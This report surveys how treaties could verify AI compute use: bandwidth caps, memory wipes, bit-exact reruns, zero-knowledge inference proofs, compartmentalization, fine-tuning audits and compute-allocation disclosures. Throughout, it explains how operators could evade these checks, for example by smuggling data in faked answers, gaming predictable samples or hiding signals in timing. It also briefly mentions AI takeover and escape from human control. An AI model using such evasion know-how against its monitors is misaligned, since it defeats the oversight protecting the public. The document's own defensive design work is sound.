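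### Updates that fit under a cap

The table shows how long various updates take to reach a rack under three of the proposed caps.

| Update | 0.1 MB/s | 10 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long file of notes (350 kilobytes) | 3.5 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Small adapter (35 megabytes) | 6 minutes | 3.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Full weights of the example model (200 gigabytes) | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 27 minutes |
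| 8-bit gradient for 10^12 weights (1 terabyte) | 116 days | 28 hours | 2.2 hours |

A cap on the link does not affect an update that the operator discards at the end of a session, because that update never leaves the rack. Only the answer crosses the link, whether the model trains on a long document or on a single problem. The earlier single-problem run of about 3.5×10^20 FLOP would take one rack at least 20 minutes at Lucid's speed.

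A cap on incoming data leaves ample room for a single adapter, but not for one per customer. A rack capped at 10 MB/s can load about 25,000 of the small adapters a day if it receives nothing else. Loading one a day for each of 100 million users would therefore use the entire allowance of about 4,000 racks. Loading a long file of notes for each user instead would use the allowance of about 40. The cap thus pushes companies towards personalising their services with text, which evaluators can at least read if the customer agrees.

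The cap is an obstacle to updating a shared model only if the update changes all the weights. At 10 MB/s, the example model's weights take 5.6 hours to arrive, slightly longer than Cursor's whole cycle. A small adapter that combines what was learned from every user arrives in seconds, wherever the training took place. An inspector can't tell from its size how much training went into it.

A bandwidth cap thus does little to prevent a fleet from learning, but it can force large changes to go through the channel that the verifier has approved for loading weights. If an agreement permits regular updates, someone has to approve each version there. If it doesn't, the cap must also keep out adapters, which requires a limit below 10 MB/s.

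### What a wipe does to memories that customers want kept

A wipe erases a customer's adapter, notes and cached conversations along with the results of any hidden training. Anything worth keeping must be stored outside the rack and reloaded afterwards. Lucid Computing's design requires outside storage even without wipes, because its router sends a customer's next request to a different rack. Lucid would move session records to a separate service and run tools such as web search outside the racks. It expects many services that use adapters to adjust easily, but expects much more disruption to fine-tuning and to sessions that depend on returning to the same machine.

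Work kept as text is the easiest to recover after a wipe. The service sends the notes or the earlier conversation with the next request, and the rack rebuilds its cache with another prefill, which takes some extra computing. A model that has been updating itself for days on one large job is harder to restore. Unless the operator saves the changed weights, the model has to process the whole history again after every wipe, and if that takes longer than the time between wipes, it never catches up.

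Saved adapters are the hardest case. The operator could bring them back through the capped link, where nobody inspects them, or through the entrance for approved weights, where someone would have to inspect up to 100 million private files. An adapter that holds a customer's writing style can be the same size as one that holds a piece of forbidden training. The strictest combination above, 0.1 MB/s with a wipe every five minutes, would keep out both kinds, because it lets in only 30 MB between wipes, which is less than one small adapter. With a wipe every hour, the same cap would let in ten small adapters.

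## Can a verifier check the computation itself?

A power meter shows that a chip is working and a bandwidth cap limits the data that reaches it, but neither can show which program produced a particular answer from a given prompt. Recomputation checks this more directly by having a second machine rerun part of the declared work and compare the result with the record. If an approved model produced an answer, running the same weights and code on the same prompt should reproduce it.

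The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, records enough evidence to identify every forward pass. Cankaya expects that coarser facts, such as a model's total training FLOP or a site's ratio of training to inference, would reveal too little about whether an operator follows the rules.

### From commitment to rerun

Before the service starts, the operator commits to its weights and inference code by handing over their hashes. The hashes don't reveal the model, but they stop the operator from swapping in another one later without the verifier noticing. Once evaluators accept the model, its hash goes on a list of approved models.

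In Cankaya's design, prompts enter and answers leave a group of monitored servers through a single network link. A tap on the link copies the passing data and hashes it. The tap runs no software that an attacker could reprogram, and it doesn't detect file boundaries. It also sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes, and the operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends nothing else. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest that matches each stretch of data to its request.

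At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must then send the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a rerun into a sealed room, where each side has a computer it trusts. Both computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model, compare the outputs and check whether the work was permitted. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

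An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different output, inspectors must investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the two computers give different results.

### How many answers to rerun

Suppose the verifier reruns each answer with probability s, and the operator has faked k answers. The chance that all of them escape is

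(1 − s)^k.

| False answers | Escape at s = 0.1% | Escape at s = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | practically never | 5% |

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so sampling works best on very large services. The fleet in the earlier example processes 10^13 tokens a day, or 10^10 answers if each takes 1,000 tokens. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, the verifier would probably catch an operator that faked one in three million of a single day's answers.

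Rerunning 0.1% of the work takes 0.1% of the site's compute if the verifier's hardware is as efficient as the site's, or 1% if it needs ten times as much compute. Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will want the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

An operator could use false answers to carry data out of the site. At four bytes per token, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens hold 12 megabytes, about a third of a small 35-megabyte adapter. Sending the whole adapter would take about 8,750 false answers. If the verifier samples 0.1% of answers, the chance that it misses every false one is about one in 6,000. Few governments would take that risk if a single discovery meant the end of a treaty.

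The formula assumes that the operator can't predict the sample. If software derives the sample from the operator's own records, the operator can keep altering the records until the sample misses the false parts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They propose drawing the sample with a random number from an outside source after the records are final. The agreement would also need a rule for operators who see the sample and refuse to answer.

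### Getting exactly the same answer

Two honest runs of a model on the same input can give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A chip adds up thousands of products for each result, and the software chooses the order based partly on how many requests it is processing together. The differences are tiny, but sometimes they change which token comes next.

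A verifier could accept approximate matches, but the operator could then choose among the acceptable outputs to encode a message, or change the software to make room for undeclared work, and blame any discrepancy on rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that verifiers mostly don't need to rely on approximate matches. Cankaya ran two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on several types of NVIDIA chip. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Using a different chip of the same type, or changing the text of the other requests in the batch, did not affect the results.

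Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during service, so an operator would have to record one extra number per forward pass. To let a verifier check the random choice of tokens, the operator would also have to record the random seed.

The one real exception came from software for some models whose weights are compressed to small integers. In that software, parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Switching to a different routine for the same model removed the problem.

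The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chip types. In most tests it reproduced single layers of a model with 4 billion weights, and he also confirmed a complete forward pass. The emulator is presumably far too slow to rerun 0.1% of a large service's work, but it could settle a dispute over one answer. Another approach is to require the operator to use software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's version ran about 20% slower, while DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown for its newer version.

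An exact match is also evidence of which chip and batch size were used, since changing either usually changes the rounding errors. But in prefill with more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting Cankaya's results, so a match there could not confirm how many requests the chip was processing.

Some mismatches will come from faulty hardware. Rerunning 0.1% of the example fleet's answers means ten million reruns a day, and one random error per million would give inspectors ten cases a day to investigate. The parties would have to measure the normal error rate before they could treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

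### Proofs instead of reruns

A rerun requires some machine to hold the model and the prompt. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to see either. The operator computes a short piece of data that the verifier can check and that the operator could not feasibly have produced unless the committed weights gave the stated output. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

These proofs used to be impractically slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites one system that needed about an hour for a model with 81 million weights, and another that took just under 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights.

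In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists several uses, including catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and helping verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

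Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measurements:

| FlashProve on one H100 | |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | about 110 tokens per second |
| Overhead per chip, compared with ordinary serving software | about 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
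| One-time commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes, good for some 16 million requests |

An overhead of 72 to 94 times would make it impractical to prove every answer, but proving 0.1% of answers adds only 7 to 9%, and proving 0.01% adds less than 1%. The true share should be lower still, because *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes its comparison as being with prefill, and a service spends much of its time on decode, which is slower per token. For a fleet serving 10^13 tokens a day with a model like Maverick, proving 0.1% of them would take about 1,050 H100s.

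Answers in long conversations take longer to prove because the proof has to cover everything the model read. At a proving speed of 110 tokens a second, an answer at the end of a 32,000-token conversation would take at least five minutes to prove, which is acceptable for a verifier who checks a sample of answers afterwards.

Song raises a more basic objection, which is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model, while the chips serve customers with a floating-point version. The two versions can produce different tokens, especially in long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and then an honest operator has no valid proof for the answer it gave. Lim and Yong found that their integer version of a model with 1.1 billion weights produced the same next token as the floating-point version at only about 85% of positions. FlashProve's integer version may be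 much closer to its original, but an agreement would still have to specify how many failed proofs to expect from an honest operator.

An operator could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version. *Sable* (2026) describes how to compute proofs of bit-exact inference on a single GPU. A proof covering 16,384 tokens involves several terabytes of intermediate values, so the program stores only the values at the boundaries between layers and recomputes the rest as needed.

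Song's own system keeps floating-point numbers. It checks a random sample of the calculations inside an answer and allows each a small rounding error. With the default settings, it would accept an answer even if nearly half of the computation in a category were wrong. This is good enough for a customer who suspects that the provider has switched to a cheaper model, because a switch would make almost all of the computation wrong. A treaty would need stricter settings. Lowering the share of wrong computation that the system tolerates to a tenth increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

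Lim and Yong also prove only part of each answer. For Llama 2 70B, they divided the computation into 163 pieces and proved five, which took 21 minutes. The five always include the first and last pieces, and the other three are random, so a single false piece in the middle has only a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of being selected. The verifier would need 160 independent checks to have a 95% chance of catching such a fault. Checking only some answers, and only part of each, can therefore make the verifier much less likely to catch cheating that is small and repeated only a few times.

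Song points out that even a perfect proof shows that the provider possesses a valid computation, but not which chip did what. An operator could train on its monitored chips and compute the answers elsewhere. Reruns have the same weakness. The tap on the link helps by tying the answers to particular servers, but a server may still have spare capacity, up to 5.9% in the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from power readings.

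FlashProve's mathematics also needs checking. Its developers used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, and wrote a second verifier in Lean as a reference. Pogorelec reports that the developers don't guarantee the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

### A reproduced output may still be training

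Training is a computation like any other, and a second machine can repeat it exactly. If an operator declares a program that takes in weights and text and outputs new weights, a rerun will confirm the declaration. Recomputation and proofs therefore establish that the operator described its work truthfully, but not that the work was inference.

A list of approved models makes this easy to fix. Inspectors read the inference code once, confirm that it contains no training, and add its hash and the hash of the weights to the list. From then on, any output that this exact package reproduces is inference on an approved model.

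Without a list of approved programs, the verifier would have to judge whether each new program trains a model. No method can do this correctly for every possible program, and an operator could make its code hard to read. An agreement could restrict operators to a simple programming language, or accept that some harmless programs will fail the check. Either way, the operator has to show the verifier its code, and inference code contains valuable trade secrets.

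Reuter and colleagues (2026) proposed a test, called compartmentalization, that doesn't require anyone to read the code. The operator freezes its weights and code as one package and hands over the hash. It then divides everything the site did into pieces, each with a recorded input and output, and every piece must satisfy three limits:

input ≤ I, output ≤ O, compute ≤ C.

To check a piece, the operator reruns it from the frozen package on a separate machine. Without seeing the text or the model, the verifier confirms that the hashes of the input and output match the record and that the piece stayed within the limits.

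The test relies on how little information inference needs. A million tokens of text take about 2 megabytes. Training on 10^12 tokens in one piece would need a million times as much input and far more compute than the limit allows.

If an operator divides the training into steps small enough to pass, it has to supply the result of each step as input to the next, because that result isn't in the frozen package. For a very large model such as Kimi K3, the result includes the weights and the optimizer's values, which take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte limit.

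The margin depends heavily on what the operator wants to train. The state of a small adapter is 35 megabytes, or about 210 megabytes with Adam's running averages and a higher-precision copy of the weights, which is only about 100 times the limit. With some fine-tuning methods, the updates can fit in even less data. Compartmentalization therefore gives strong protection against training a new frontier model, but much weaker protection against making a small change to an existing one.

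Some ordinary services would also exceed the limit. A video stream at 5 megabits a second passes 2 megabytes in just over three seconds, so an agent that watches a screen needs a looser limit or a separate rule. Text fits within the limit if the rerun starts from the whole conversation, but not if it starts from the cache, which takes 10 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens in the earlier example.

Whether this works also depends on how often the operator may freeze a new package, because a package can hold terabytes of training state. If a company could replace its package every five hours, the interval at which Cursor retrains, each replacement could advance a training run by one large step. The verifier would have to inspect every new package or allow very few of them.

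### When the approved model changes

All these checks test an output against fixed weights. A model that learns during use no longer has the approved weights after its first update, so even an honest operator would fail the check. How to repair this depends on where the update goes.

Weight updates are easiest to check when the operator discards them after the session. The starting weights, the update procedure and the text the model read fully determine the changed weights. If the approved list contains the procedure as well as the weights, a verifier can reproduce the answer by rerunning the session from the start, with only text as input. For the design that updates a quarter of its layers while reading, the rerun takes roughly 3ND FLOP instead of 2ND.

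This kind of learning even satisfies compartmentalization, as long as the session is short. If compute were limited to what the model needs to read a million tokens, plus some room for updates, the model could still train on a long document. The limit would rule out the search by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who trained a model on a single research problem. That search used about 1,500 times as much compute, and an operator that split it into short pieces would have to pass the adapter from each piece to the next as input.

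Rerunning a backward pass exactly is also possible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training repeatable adds 1.6 to 8.2% overhead for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Cankaya reports lower overhead, but only for inference.

### Persistent state as an input

If the system keeps state between sessions, a verifier can't rerun a session from the approved package alone. The verifier also needs the saved state as an input and needs to know where it came from.

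A verifier can simply rerun an answer that relied on notes, because the notes are part of the prompt and the answer should come out the same. A long notes file of 350 kilobytes fits within a 2-megabyte limit. But the rerun shows only that the answer follows from the notes, and a stronger model that no verifier has seen could have written them. To rule that out, the operator would have to keep the record of the sessions in which its own model wrote each note.

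Every saved version of an adapter needs a record with at least four items: the hash of the old adapter, the hash of the text the model learned from, the update procedure with its random seeds, and the hash of the new adapter. Each request then identifies the adapter it used. A verifier can pick any record and repeat the update to check whether it produces the new adapter. If the operator has secretly brought in an adapter from another site, no true record will contain an update that produces it.

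Sampling works well for adapters that serve one person each. In the fleet example, 100 million users each have an adapter that trains on 1,000 tokens a day. To check 0.1% of the updates, a verifier repeats 100,000 of them, which takes about 6×10^19 FLOP, or 0.003% of the 2×10^24 FLOP the fleet uses in a day.

Sampling fails for an update that everyone shares. By the formula, a verifier is likely to catch cheating that requires thousands of false records, but a company can replace a shared model with a single false record. Sampling 0.1% of records would miss that one 99.9% of the time, so the verifier has to check every shared update.

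### Auditing a permitted update

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built a system for checking fine-tuning. It is designed for a client who pays another company to train an adapter and wants to know whether the company did the agreed work.

The company saves a hash of every training step and, at intervals, a checkpoint from which training could resume. Besides the weights, each checkpoint must include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the training data. The auditor picks steps at random only after training has ended and the company has sealed the records. For each step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to that step.

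The method reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In one audit of a 7-billion-weight model, it also detected a false report of how much an update had changed the weights.

Checking a few steps catches few isolated faults. If an auditor draws 10 steps out of 200, it has a 5% chance of finding a single false step. If ten steps are false, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by drawing more of the sample from steps with unusual reported values. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate. However, skipped updates mostly looked normal, and in one such case the audit took 38% longer than with a purely random sample. Xia and colleagues also set the size of each sample knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know.

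A treaty verifier worries more about extra training than skipped training, and a single falsified training step could bring in weights from another site. Repeating the whole update is therefore safest for a shared model. In the fleet example, training takes 3% as much compute as serving, so a full repeat would add another 3%. On hardware that needed ten times as much compute for the repeat, it would add 30%, and the verifier would probably have to accept checking only a sample.

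Reinforcement learning updates need longer records because the training text consists of rollouts. A verifier can rerun those too if it knows which version of the model generated them. Prime Intellect's servers load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so the record would have to mark the token at which each change occurred.

Proofs could one day replace repeating the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for pretraining in which the operator commits to its data and method, hashes intermediate results during the run, and proves on request that randomly chosen steps were computed correctly. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system, and its design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixtures of experts,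 both of which Cursor's Composer uses.

Even an accurately recorded update can be harmful, so someone still has to test the new version. Xia and colleagues exclude the case in which the agreed data is bad, since repeating the training would only confirm that the model learned from it.

### Who sees what

| Design | Prompts and answers | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun in a sealed room | enter the verifier's computer; only the result leaves | same | same |
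| Compartmentalization | stay with the operator | stay with the operator | stay with the operator, apart from sizes and compute |
| FlashProve-Next | known to whoever checks the proof | hidden | mostly hidden |
| ReplayAudit | auditor sees the training text | auditor sees them | auditor sees them |

The sealed room protects weights better than it protects short pieces of information. If shielding limited secret leaks to one kilobit per second, leaking a model with 10^12 one-byte weights would take about 250 years. Leaking a 1,000-token prompt would take half a minute, and a written description of a new training method would take perhaps a few minutes.

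Cankaya's design sends every result through equipment controlled by the operator to strip out signals hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the operator and the verifier would agree on a maximum number of faults.

Proofs hide the model well, but FlashProve-Next assumes that whoever checks the proof already has the request and the visible answer. That suits a customer checking their own conversation, but a foreign inspector would need a version that also hides the conversation. Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs hide anything.

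Learning from users makes privacy harder to protect under every design that repeats the training. To repeat an update, a machine needs the text behind it, and for a deployed model that text is customers' conversations. ReplayAudit shows the conversations to the auditor, while a sealed room would at least confine them to a machine. Checking each shared update before release, instead of sampling old ones months later, would let the operator keep the conversations for only hours or days.

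## What rules could replace or supplement the line between training and inference?

Reruns and proofs can show which computation was run, but an agreement must still specify which computations are allowed. It could keep the line between training and inference and verify inference first. It could also require a record of every workload, limit compute by its purpose, supervise inference itself, or regulate models by their tested abilities and companies by their size.

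A single case makes the options easier to compare. Suppose a company offers an assistant, built on the example model with 10^11 weights, to 100 million customers. Each customer has a 35-megabyte adapter that trains on 1,000 tokens of that customer's text a day. Once a month, the company merges what the adapters have learned into the shared model. As in the earlier fleet example, each adapter receives 6×10^14 FLOP of training a day, so a month's training comes to

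10^8 × 30 × 6×10^14 = 1.8×10^24 FLOP.

Merging the adapters can take almost no computing. At 2 bytes per number, an adapter holds 17.5 million numbers, so averaging 100 million adapters takes about 1.75×10^15 additions, roughly the computing needed to generate nine answers of 1,000 tokens. An inspector who measured only the merge would miss the training that went into the adapters, which equals 30% of the original run, though averaging may lose much of what they learned.

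### Verifying inference first

AI 2040's *Plan A* keeps the line between training and inference. It recommends first developing inference-only verification (checking that monitored chips do nothing except run approved models), then training verification (checking that permitted training stays within agreed limits).

Inference-only verification is the simpler of the two, because a list of approved weights and code settles in advance what the chips may do. It could also give governments time to develop something better. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that any one of several simple measures, such as frequent memory wipes, would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. If the measures took a year to install, governments would have two years in total. *Introducing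 Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

A pause would be much more costly without tools to verify AI workloads. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With verification, the data centres could run again.

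Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against committing all or most technical and political effort to this approach. She does not consider it useless or argue for rushing into training verification instead. She says inference-only verification could support a coordinated global pause on training, while training verification is arguably harder to build but would allow some training to continue.

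The tools needed therefore depend on which agreement governments reach first. If they agree to a pause, inference-only verification covers every declared site. If they agree only to slow down, some sites will be training legally from the first day, and inference-only tools can't show whether that training stays within its limits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of their training proofs to take about 36 months. If developers start on such tools only after finishing inference verification, negotiators might be able to verify a pause but not the slowdown that governments are willing to sign.

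Plan A's full logging of sites that train needs less new technology, but it would expose most companies' secret methods. The estimate that developers would take at least a year to find a workaround also assumes that AI won't rapidly accelerate research, though many supporters of a slowdown expect it to. Lui's caution seems justified on both points.

A strict inference-only rule would ban the assistant's adapters, because a model with a customer's adapter no longer has the approved weights. The company could switch to text notes, which the rule would allow, or inspectors could approve the update procedure along with the weights. Under Plan A, the merged model could leave the R&D site in a little over two days, which is manageable for a monthly release. But if the company trained the shared model on customers' text instead of averaging adapters, some of that text could enter the R&D site's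 database of training data and so leave the private part of the system.

### Evidence about every workload

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya rejects compute totals as the basis for a serious agreement. The rules he has in mind include requiring companies to register every version of a model along with its training data, requiring them to run only approved systems, even internally, and forbidding uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Totals are of little use for checking compliance with such rules. For example, the assistant's totals are practically the same whether the company averages the adapters or keeps them separate.

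He therefore wants evidence about every forward pass, including when it ran and on what hardware. The main evidence would be the input and output tokens, possibly with hashes of the model's intermediate results. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, and that a system that could detect it could also detect unapproved models and covert training.

The system would not have to be perfect, because a state that cheats secretly has to avoid detection every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it expects to gain from cheating, a detection chance above 5% is enough.

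Cankaya asks whether recording every forward pass is too ambitious. More evidence also means more anomalies to explain. Deterrence weakens if a state can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if its rival treats every software bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalating because of ambiguous signs. The parties would need to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that always ends by attributing a mismatch to either error or malice.

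For the assistant, the records would be small, since one 32-byte hash per adapter per day comes to 96 gigabytes a month. Storing every daily version of the adapters would take 3.5 petabytes a day. The company could instead store the text the adapters learned from, which takes only about 400 gigabytes a day, nearly 9,000 times less, and recompute them from it. A rule that requires evidence about every update therefore gives the company a strong reason to keep conversations that it could otherwise delete, even though the verifier would hold only hashes.

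Averaging makes the merge easier to audit than other shared updates, where a single false record can replace the whole model. In an average of 100 million adapters, one false adapter has a weight of one in 100 million, as long as the approved procedure limits how large its numbers can be. To give foreign training even 1% of the weight, the company would have to include a million false adapters, and a random check of 0.1% of all the adapters would almost certainly find some. The verifier could also repeat the whole averaging step, which would show how the company made the new model but not what the model can do.

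Cankaya wants a system, built mostly from off-the-shelf parts, that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. His design is still a working draft, which he published to attract criticism, and he considers its threat model underdeveloped.

### Accounting for compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose asking what a company used its chips for. "Pacing" means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. Each AI company would log all its compute in GPU-hours, calculate the share that went to making AI more capable, and publish the result in a "verified compute allocation disclosure" for an outside auditor to check.

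Each log entry gives the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours. For a research job, the company also records the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer inference, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the session feeds into training, and keeps a transcript unless the customer has zero data retention. Inference inside the company needs similar entries, with links to any research jobs it launched.

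Software and human reviewers then separate capabilities work from everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. Dean and Larsen admit they can't give a precise definition. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with compute it labels as something else.

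In this scheme, reinforcement-learning rollouts are internal inference, and they count as capabilities work when they help train a more capable model. This avoids the European dispute over whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update. The scheme also has a separate category for customer sessions that the company later trains on. The table gives the two example disclosures.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
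|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to put a lasting agreement in place. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

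Every two weeks, companies might publish descriptions of about 30 projects they class as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the chance that none of the 30 was mislabelled would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it had mislabelled 1%, the chance would be 74%. The sample also helps only if the descriptions are honest, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later moving to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation.

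Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They identify seven attacks, including using compute outside the company and classifying capabilities work as something else. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, though this figure is an estimate for a proposed system rather than the result of a trial audit.

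If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That is still far below the 66% in the example, so the accounting could confirm a large shift away from research. It could not enforce a FLOP limit on a single model, because the assistant's fleet performs about 2×10^24 FLOP a day, and 6% of that would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over eight days.

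The cap would barely restrict the assistant's learning. Training the adapters takes about 3% of the fleet's FLOP, and serving the sessions they learn from takes another 1%. The 4% total is well under a 15% cap and smaller than the estimated error. A disclosure would usefully record that customer sessions feed into training, but GPU-hours are a poor measure of improvement, because a few spent on good data can improve a model more than many spent on failed experiments.

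Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs this kind of accounting. The auditor must confirm that the visible chips did what the company reported and that no other chips did forbidden work. The second requirement applies to every rule. The case for classifying work by purpose is narrower and depends on what happens to research during a slowdown. If a rule only delays large training runs, Lifland expects better algorithms to accumulate unused. Progress could then jump when the runs resume, and someone could steal the algorithms before then. A cap on all capabilities work would also slow the small experiments that produce these algorithms.

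The scheme needs mostly ordinary logging software, so companies could start soon. Customers lose privacy when the company keeps their transcripts for audit. Sessions with zero data retention avoid this, but they leave the auditor less evidence that a customer account was not used for the company's own research.

### Governing inference directly

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines what regulators could do if they supervised how models are run instead of how they are created. He rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen could build on commercial technology that a major provider already has. The ratings show that the technology exists, but not that a regulator could depend on it. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

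Those ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. He also warns that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although filters outside it can remain. Both findings matter for the assistant because the same company runs the model and trains the adapters. Any of the 100 million adapters could weaken the model's refusals, even by accident, so a regulator would have to rely on the outside filters.

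The company would also have to confirm which model and adapter produced each answer. With proofs like those Anthropic is developing, each new version of an adapter would need its own commitment. Identity checks are harder for inference than for training. A cloud provider can question a few large customers who rent thousands of chips for weeks, but an inference provider receives huge numbers of small, often automated requests, and one user can spread a project over many accounts. People can also run compressed models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them.

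Direct supervision would intrude on privacy more than the other options, because monitoring requests exposes what individual people ask, while monitoring a training run mainly exposes a company's secrets. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Direct supervision could stop a customer from using the assistant for a crime, but it would miss a gradual rise in the shared model's general ability if no single request looked dangerous.

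Hardware could provide another way to control inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on the same four-point scale. Cloud companies already hold billing records that show who used which chips and for how long. Workload classification can be deployed where the operator cooperates, and it recognised training with 95% accuracy in one dataset covering ten model designs. The least mature tools are the ones a treaty would need most, including meters inside the chip and proofs of how a developer trained a model.

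An on-chip meter would enforce an allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. One proposal puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has a working prototype. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies by then.

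A meter that counts every operation doesn't need a definition of training, but a cap based on it would restrict inference just as much. Serving customers takes about 97% of the assistant's FLOP, so the cap would have to cut the service drastically before it forced the company to stop training. Such a meter is better suited to limiting total computing power than to limiting learning.

### Testing the model or regulating the company

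A regulator could test what a model can do, regardless of how the company made it. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised and interpretable safety benchmarks that include checks based on formal reasoning. Taylor, who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, warns that the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than the capacity to check them.

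Some supporters of pacing would put the burden of proof on AI companies. Before deploying a model, a company would have to present a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

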